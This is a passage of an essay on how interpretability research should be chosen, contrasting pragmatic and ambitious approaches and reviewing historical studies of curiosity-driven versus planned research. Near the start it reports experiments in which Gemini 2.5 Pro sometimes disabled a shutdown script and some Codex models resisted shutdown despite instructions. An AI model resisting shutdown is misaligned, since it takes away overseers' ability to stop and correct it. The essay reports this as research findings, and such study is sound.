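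Google DeepMind's researchers learned this from their own mistakes. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and improved the reconstructions, but they didn't know how good a reconstruction had to be. They felt they learned far more about the method when they tried it on tasks like detecting harmful requests.

They also advised people to try the simplest methods first, much as Segerie had. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer when it learned that the computer would shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looks like an attempt at self-preservation. The team read the model's written reasoning and formed a duller hypothesis, that the model was confused about which instruction came first. When they added a sentence to say that shutdown took priority over everything else, Gemini always complied. They never had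 to look at its activations. (Another group, Palisade, found that some Codex models occasionally resisted even with the extra sentence, so confusion may not explain every case.)

The team still wanted some research to follow curiosity, because people don't yet know how to do interpretability well and exploration is a powerful source of new ideas. But it warned that "being intellectually satisfying isn't the same as being important". It recommended starting with something that resembles future systems, exploring freely for about two weeks, and then looking for a task that could confirm the findings. It advised researchers who can't find one to stop, or to extend the period once at most. Work on toy networks and old models such as GPT-2 Small has to meet a higher standard, because the findings may not carry over to advanced models.

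A project by Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin shows how this can work. They wanted to know what a language model learns when developers train it to reason, so they compared a reasoning model with the model it came from. For each word, they calculated how far apart the two models' predictions were, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p ln(p / q)

Here p is the probability the reasoning model gives to each possible next word, and q is the probability the original model gives to it. If both models give "Wait" 50% and some other word 50%, D is 0. If the original model instead gives "Wait" only 1% and the other word 99%, D is about 1.6. Venhoff and Arcuschin found that large differences were rare and mostly came at the start of certain sentences, such as those where the reasoning model writes "Wait" and goes back to correct itself.

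When the researchers wrote "Wait" for the original model, it was fairly good at continuing the correction, so they suspected that it could already correct itself but couldn't identify when to do so. They tested this with a hybrid in which the original model did the writing and the reasoning model only determined when to go back. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's advantage. The researchers had arrived at the hypothesis through curiosity and chose the test afterwards.

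One objection to this approach is that it sacrifices breakthroughs for quick results. The team replied that "this might be true", and its members disagreed about how much basic research to do. They agreed that some of the field should pursue it, but thought too many researchers already did because they enjoy it. They therefore thought a new researcher would probably do more good with a pragmatic project.

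### In defence of the deeper result

Four days later Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which argued for trying to understand neural networks completely. He compared testing a model from the outside to fixing a program by making it print messages while it runs. Each message reveals very little, and it can take many to notice a mistaken assumption. A debugger, which lets the programmer stop the program and inspect it, can expose several at once. Gao also thought that people who know why an alignment method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working, which matters because future AI will probably differ from today's.

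He accepted that research needs good feedback, but thought ambitious research could have it too. Causal scrubbing, for example, tests an explanation by replacing activations that the explanation implies don't matter with ones from different inputs, then measuring how much worse the model becomes. In a study of induction heads in a two-layer model, which Segerie had cited as a discouraging example, researchers refined their explanation four times and recovered 86% of the loss. If the intact model had a loss of 3 and destroying the behaviour raised it to 5, recovering 86% of the difference would bring the loss back down to 3.28.

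Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests that Gao and others can think of. He sees this as a reason to use weaker tests for now and gradually make them harder. He also points to progress since 2022, when researchers explained how a small model chooses the right name to complete a sentence. Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in all. OpenAI's newer circuits explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But these circuits come from models that OpenAI trained specially to be readable, and Gao can only guess that the approach will extend to existing models.

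One reader objected that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that even a complete answer to a single question would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it. If the goal is only to give better answers than people can now, the reader asked, why not call it pragmatic interpretability? Another reader defended the ambitious approach over the alternatives. This reader raised the old worry that a model corrected with a simple signal of deception will learn to hide the signal, and argued that a deeper understanding might let developers find and fix the cause of the problem.

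Ngo objected to the emphasis on results within about ten years, which he thought would create a "sense of scarcity and tension" and lead people away from important discoveries. In the comments on Google DeepMind's paper, he called for more research that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence. Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from limited improvements, and that these could determine whether a catastrophe happens. Another commenter asked whether curiosity had created the danger by driving much of the progress in AI. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had tried to understand thinking, and that with deep learning the field set this aside to pursue measurable scores. This history is very selective, since many of the people who built deep learning were curious too.

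Bau questioned whether safety should be the only standard. He divides his laboratory's work into catching deception, helping people understand the world in an age of intelligent machines, and finding out what thinking is. He expects the pragmatic turn to bring more work on deception, but he considers helping people understand the world the most important aim, and he defended research into what thinking is even where it has no practical use. Someone who shares these aims can agree fully with DeepMind's team about reducing the risks of AI and still choose different projects.

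Yogesh's later reply, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, attacks the idea that the field can pursue understanding and measurable results together. Yogesh argues that looking inside a model takes extra effort, but researchers then compare the results with those of methods that don't look inside, and keep whichever methods perform best, whether or not they explain anything. Yogesh's example is the natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in English. Nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and the tool may describe thoughts the model never had, so it is unreliable both as an explanation and as a monitor.

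DeepMind's paper partly addresses Yogesh's worry. For research that aims at understanding, a proxy task can be any prediction that might turn out to be false. For example, the team had claimed that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses a request. If so, removing that direction should make the model comply, which anyone can check without a comparison to a rival method. But the team does insist on such comparisons for research on methods, which it considers more relevant to safety at present, so the worry still applies there.

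### Time, partial knowledge and tests

The two sides disagree partly about how soon powerful AI will arrive. DeepMind's team considers arrival within two to five years likely enough to value work that pays off in that time. Some of Gao's supporters think it may take longer, and that AI systems could do much of the interpretability work. Suppose a full understanding would be worth ten times as much as a pragmatic tool, but would take eight years and have a 20% chance of success, while the tool would take two years and have a 60% chance. If there is a 30% chance that powerful AI is over eight years away and a 90% chance that it is over two years away, the ambitious project has an expected value of 10 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.6, compared with 1 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54, for the tool. If the 30% falls to 20%, the ambitious project's expected value falls to 0.4. Nobody knows these numbers well enough to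 settle the disagreement this way. The team also says it would want regular feedback even if powerful AI were 20 years away, so longer forecasts alone wouldn't change its mind.

They also disagree about whether a partial explanation is useful. One commenter on Segerie's post thought mechanistic interpretability would probably have to succeed almost completely to be worth much. He said its explanations typically predict text or images less well than a far smaller model could. In the example above, a score of 86% might sound impressive, but a much smaller network might also reach the same loss of 3.28. DeepMind's team thinks a model's behaviour depends on some clear structure and a long tail of messy rules, and that researchers can do a lot with the clear structure. How complete an explanation must be depends on its use. The researchers who steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 understood very little of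 the model, which was enough to reveal that a perfect test score was misleading but would not have been enough for the guarantees Nanda once hoped for.

Gao and DeepMind's team disagree about curiosity, but both want researchers to test their ideas. They differ more over when to do so. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic finds objective tasks useful at the end of a project but not much help along the way. One of its projects, led by Christina Lu, began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chatbot plays. The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent this character. Only then could they ask something measurable, such as whether strengthening the direction made the model harder to jailbreak.

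Google DeepMind's paper praises the project and accepts that it might have produced nothing if the researchers had looked for proxy tasks from the start. Under a two-week limit with one two-week extension, they might well have had to stop before they found anything. The paper justifies the exception by citing Lindsey's good judgement and his team's early access to new models, which still hold a lot to discover. It doesn't expect most of its readers to have either advantage.

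## What the case can show about curiosity as a guide to research

It is tempting to draw a lesson from this history. A few people looked inside neural networks because they wanted to know what was there, and within about ten years their methods had become part of the effort to make advanced AI safe. Researchers should therefore follow their curiosity and let the uses come later. The argument needs four claims to be true:

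1. Curiosity led people to study the inside of neural networks.
2. The research became valuable for AI safety.
3. Without that curiosity, it would have happened much later or not at all.
4. Curiosity-led projects generally turn out better than planned ones.

Curiosity probably brought Chris Olah to the subject, but few of the other early researchers gave it as their only reason, and Olah was working on safety by 2016. At best, the history shows what can happen when curiosity is one of several motives.

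Interpretability research became popular in AI safety, but its popularity doesn't show that it is useful. It has helped people interpret some safety tests, but its effect on decisions to release models is unproven. If many people do basic interpretability research because they enjoy it, as Google DeepMind's team thinks, curiosity may have made the field grow without making it more valuable.

There is some evidence that a planned safety programme would have missed interpretability. One built on the five problems that Olah, Amodei and their colleagues listed in 2016 would have left it out, though that was only one group's list. But some methods, such as activation patching, had more than one origin, so the methods would probably have arrived without any one of the early researchers, perhaps a few years later.

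### Judging by the winners

The claim that curiosity generally works better is the hardest to support with a success story. Suppose researchers start 100 projects out of curiosity and 100 with a planned use, and five of the curiosity-led projects succeed, compared with ten of the planned ones. Planning has worked twice as often. But people enjoy stories about lucky surprises, so all five curiosity-led successes become famous and only three of the planned ones do. Someone who knows only the eight famous cases will notice that five of them began in curiosity, and may conclude that curiosity works better.

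A defender of curiosity could reply that some successes are worth much more than others. If four of the five curiosity-led successes are worth 1 each and the fifth is worth 20, they total 24, while the ten planned successes, at 1 each, total only 10. Research may well be like this, but then even an honest comparison can give the wrong answer. If each curiosity-led project has a 1% chance of such a large success, a group of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. Planning would then look better in more than a third of such comparisons, even though curiosity was worth more on average.

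Interpretability is one of the famous cases. People look to it for lessons about curiosity because it grew into a large field, and they rarely look to a topic that five people studied for two years and dropped.

For a fair comparison, someone would have to record the reason for each project at the start, before anyone knew the results, then follow all the projects for decades and add up the time and money spent, including on those that failed. People who didn't know the reasons would then judge the results. For interpretability, the total would include the time Olah spent on early dead ends and the work of people who gave up without publishing anything. The comparison would also need an estimate of what others would have discovered anyway. If a curious researcher finds a method in 2015 that an engineer would have found in 2017, curiosity deserves credit only for the two extra years of the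 method's use.

### Three attempts to trace useful inventions

The best-known studies of the question work in the opposite direction, starting with successful inventions and tracing them back to the research behind them.

In the 1960s the US Department of Defense did this for 20 weapon systems and other pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris missile and the C-141 transport plane. The final report is *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering. Teams of specialists identified what was new in each system compared with its predecessor, then looked for the "events" that had made it possible. An event was a novel idea together with the work of examining or testing it. Each team had about three months, and the teams described 710 events in total.

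Of the events, 9% counted as science and 91% as technology. Only 0.3%, or about two events, came from undirected science, meaning research to extend knowledge rather than to solve an assigned problem. Sherwin and Isenson's article *Project Hindsight*, published in *Science*, emphasized that better weapons came from many innovations working together. Only 10% of these innovations had existed when the earlier system was designed.

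Many scientists were unhappy with the study. *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study*, a news item in *Physics Today*, reported that federal programme officers doubted the study had any direct relevance to the usefulness of basic research in general. The final report itself warned that the teams had studied only successes, had no control group and had looked only at work done after 1945, so nobody could draw valid conclusions about the long-term value of undirected research. It also acknowledged that failures are hard to define. The Navaho missile, for example, never entered service but provided a lot of technology for other projects.

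Undirected research had also helped in ways the teams didn't count as events. Universities had trained most of the people who made the innovations, and scientists had developed instruments that engineers later used. The report added that people who didn't know wave mechanics were unlikely to have invented the transistor, however much they wanted a smaller amplifier.

The National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's undirected research, commissioned a study in response. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) examined five civilian innovations: the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the video tape recorder, the magnetic ferrites used in computer memory, and matrix isolation, a technique for studying unstable molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas. It traced the events behind them as far back as the 1850s and classified about 70%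 as "nonmission" research, which seeks knowledge without special regard for its application. Such research was most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

In 1976 the medical researchers Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps published a study of ten major advances in the treatment of heart and lung disease. With the help of consultants, they selected 529 articles that had been essential to these advances. They found that 41% of the articles reported work that had no clinical aim at the time, and that 62% reported basic research. At least 21% of the articles must therefore have reported basic research that did have a clinical aim.

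Supporters of basic research often cited the study, but others questioned its methods. The medical editor Richard Smith called it "unscientific" in 1987 and asked for bigger and better studies. Grant, Green and Mason (2003), in *From Bedside to Bench*, tried to repeat it for newborn intensive care and concluded that the method as published was not repeatable, reliable or valid. They then asked experts to identify five important advances and traced the research behind them through publication databases. Only 2% to 21% of it was basic. They warned against reading too much into these figures, because their own method also had serious limitations. Speaking of Research, a group that defends research on animals, answered a critic of Comroe and Dripps in 2010 with *In defense of “The scientific basis for the support of biomedical science”*.

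### Why the answers differ so much

Part of the gap between 0.3% and 70% comes from how far back the researchers looked. In the civilian study, 70% of the nonmission events happened at least 20 years before the innovation, so a study limited to the last 20 years would have missed them. Out of 100 events, it would have found only 21 of the 70 nonmission ones. Even if it had found all 30 of the others, the nonmission share would still have been 21 out of 51, or 41%, so the shorter period can't explain the whole gap.

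The two studies also traced different kinds of invention. The Defense Department compared improved weapons with older ones and left out the science that both had in common. It also counted ideas that came up while engineers were developing the weapon, and these made up about 60% of the events for the Minuteman II missile. The civilian study traced each new invention only until it was introduced, so it excluded later improvements, which are probably mostly the work of engineers.

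Counting events gives the transistor no more weight than a small improvement to a single component. Definitions also affected the results. Comroe and Dripps defined basic research broadly enough to include any attempt to explain the mechanism behind an observation, even in a study of patients. This helps explain why their figure for basic research was so much higher than their figure for work without a clinical aim.

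The people doing the classifying were also not neutral. Military and civilian staff of the Defense Department did most of the tracing for its study, which found that the department's own research had served it well. The National Science Foundation paid for the study that favoured nonmission research, and each team on that study had a lot of freedom in classifying events. The records could be biased too. One of the Defense Department's teams noted that companies were happy to send reports of their contributions, while government laboratories often lacked the time, records or motivation to do the same.

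The results can be explained without deliberate distortion. When two Defense Department teams independently studied the same torpedo, the larger of their two sets of events included about 90% of the smaller one. People who share a definition and a time limit can agree closely with each other and still get a very different answer from people who use a different definition and time limit. Tracing more weapons in the same way wouldn't solve the selection problem. Between 2004 and 2006, Chait, Lyons and colleagues traced the technology in four more weapons, including the Abrams tank and the Apache helicopter, but these had all reached full production too.

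These percentages also aren't success rates. Suppose 70% of the research behind useful inventions was undirected, but undirected research took up 90% of the effort. Directed research would then have contributed almost four times as much per unit of effort. The studies also classified research mainly by its purpose, so they can't show how often curiosity was the real motive.

### Useless knowledge, Pasteur and misleading goals

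Abraham Flexner, the first director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, made the classic case for curiosity in his 1939 essay *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge*. He credited radio to James Clerk Maxwell, who worked out the theory of electromagnetic waves, and Heinrich Hertz, who detected them, because neither had cared about practical uses. Guglielmo Marconi usually got the credit, but Flexner thought someone like him was bound to come along once Maxwell and Hertz had done their work.

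But that reasoning also applies to Hertz. Oliver Lodge was studying electromagnetic waves along wires at about the same time, so someone else would probably have made Hertz's discovery soon anyway. Flexner's examples are also famous successes, although he accepted that giving scholars freedom would waste some money. His second argument doesn't depend on success rates. He valued intellectual freedom for its own sake and didn't want scholars to have to justify their work by its eventual use. David Bau similarly defends research into what thinking is.

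The political scientist Donald Stokes thought it was a mistake to treat curiosity and usefulness as opposites. In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), he asked two separate questions about research: does it seek fundamental understanding, and does it have a use in view? Louis Pasteur's work did both. He helped a manufacturer whose beetroot alcohol was spoiling, and his studies of fermentation also helped to found microbiology. Interpretability research has examples of all four combinations:

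| Seeks general understanding? | Has a use in view? | Stokes's example | Example from interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Niels Bohr's research on the atom | Szegedy's test of whether single neurons are special |
| Yes | Yes | Pasteur's research on microbes | Zeiler and Fergus's pictures, which they also used to improve a classifier |
| No | Yes | Thomas Edison's electric lighting | A linear probe that only flags harmful requests |
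| No | No | A field guide to birds | The catalogue of neurons in the first five layers of InceptionV1, taken by itself |

Some work is hard to classify. The text of *Zoom In* puts it in Bohr's quadrant, but what Olah had already told Evan Hubinger about safety puts it in Pasteur's. *Toy Models of Superposition* is closest to Pasteur's quadrant, since both curiosity and safety motivated it.

Much of the interpretability research that later mattered for safety came from people motivated by both curiosity and concern about safety. That makes their work a poor test of curiosity as a guide to research, because we can't tell which motive led to the results. The history fits Stokes's view better than Flexner's.

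The AI researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman object to planning for a different reason. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), they argue that the steps towards an ambitious goal often don't resemble it. Vacuum tubes were necessary for the first electronic computers, but nobody who wanted a computer in the nineteenth century would have started by inventing them. Someone who keeps only the ideas that seem to lead towards the goal may therefore throw away the ones they need.

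They tested this idea with simulated robots in mazes. One program repeatedly selected the robots that finished closest to the exit and made slightly altered copies of them. Another program selected the robots that finished in places where few others had been. In the harder maze, the first program succeeded in 3 of 40 runs and the second in 39. The first program kept selecting robots in dead ends close to the exit, because getting around the walls meant moving away from the exit for a while.

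The experiment shows that a sensible measure of progress can be worse than none, but Stanley and Lehman chose a maze with misleading dead ends. When they opened its outer wall so that robots could wander off in any direction, the search for novelty rarely succeeded either. Research may be more like the open maze, with endless new things to discover and few that matter. But Stanley and Lehman rely on people's sense of what is interesting, not on novelty alone, and they don't object to planning for modest goals.

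The history of interpretability gives Stanley and Lehman some support. DeepDream's pictures of dogs in the clouds didn't look like a step towards auditing a chatbot, but they led to better feature visualization, which led to the study of circuits. Google DeepMind's proxy tasks are the kind of measure that Stanley and Lehman distrust. But Olah was already thinking about audits by 2019, before the Circuits thread began, so part of this work did have a goal.

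### How researchers advise each other to choose

People in the rationality and AI safety communities often quote the mathematician Richard Hamming, who used to ask his colleagues at Bell Labs what the important problems in their field were, and later why they weren't working on them. Hamming counted a problem as important only if someone had a reasonable way to attack it. He excluded antigravity for this reason, even though it would be extremely valuable.

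In his second interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah used the word "taste" for the ability to choose good problems and good ways of approaching them. He thought taste was harder to develop than technique, because a researcher may have to finish a project to learn whether it was a good choice. He suggested a quicker exercise in which researchers list problems that might be important and ask a mentor to rate each one from one to ten. If they disagree about a problem, they can discuss it, or the researcher can try the experiment and see who was right.

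Olah also advised people to consider what others are already doing. Someone who joins a popular field may bring a discovery forward by a week or a month, which he thought could still be very worthwhile. He usually tried to find problems that others undervalued. His unusual combination of skills also helped. He wasn't exceptional at machine learning or at drawing, he said, but for a while he was quite possibly the best in the world at the two together.

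These suggestions can conflict, because a mentor who shares the field's opinions will rate an undervalued problem poorly. But most problems that experts rate poorly probably deserve it, and being ahead of the field feels much the same as being wrong. Curiosity can keep someone working on a problem for years without encouragement, as it did with Olah, but it is of limited help in telling the two apart, because people can be just as curious about a problem that doesn't matter.

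Supporters of theories of change, such as Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, want researchers to explain how a project would help before they spend years on it. Writing down the steps can show that a plan is unlikely to work even when each step probably will. If a project needs five things to go right and each has an independent 80% chance, the chance that all five do is only 33%. A researcher can then look for the weakest step and test it first.

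Apart from Richard Ngo's objection about the greatest breakthroughs, theories of change are also easy to write for almost anything. Neel Nanda quickly collected 19 of them for interpretability, a field that already existed. A theory of change can guide the choice of a project only if the researcher is willing to drop the project when the theory turns out to be weak.

### Curiosity first, then a test

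One compromise is to let curiosity suggest the questions and use a theory of change to decide how much work to put into them. Google DeepMind's advice to explore for about two weeks and then look for a measurable task is a version of this. Suppose a researcher has ten ideas, one of which is valuable, and each would take 50 weeks to pursue fully. Pursuing all ten takes 500 weeks and produces one valuable result. Suppose instead that the researcher spends two weeks on each idea and fully pursues only those that pass a test, which the valuable idea has a 60% chance of passing and each of the others a 20% chance. On average, 2.4 ideas pass, so the work takes 20 + 2.4 × 50 = 140 weeks for a 60% chance of a valuable result, or about 233 weeks per valuable result.

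The compromise therefore saves more than half the time, as long as two weeks are enough to recognize a promising idea. If valuable ideas tend to look pointless at first, the same test may do harm. If the valuable idea has only a 10% chance of passing, each valuable result takes 1,150 weeks, more than twice as long as when every idea is pursued. In this example, the test saves time only if that chance is at least 24%.

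Supporters and critics of theories of change disagree mainly about this number. It may be high for an ordinary monitoring tool and low for a new way of thinking about neural networks. Olah took about two years to turn DeepDream into a scientific tool, so a strict two-week test might have ended that work. But exploration can also go on too long, as DeepMind's team found with sparse autoencoders.

The history of interpretability loosely fits the compromise, though nobody planned it that way. The early work needed only a few people and ordinary research grants. Open Philanthropy began asking for theories of impact in 2021, when it was preparing to spend millions of dollars. By then, researchers had results from image classifiers that a funder could examine.

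When one funder rejects an idea, the researcher may also be able to take it to another. In several cases that the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering examined, scientists had disagreed with their colleagues about which approach was worth pursuing, moved elsewhere, found new funding and produced something the military later used. Its report recommended several sources of funding for every field. Universities, technology companies and safety funders supported interpretability for different reasons, and researchers didn't have to satisfy all of them at once.
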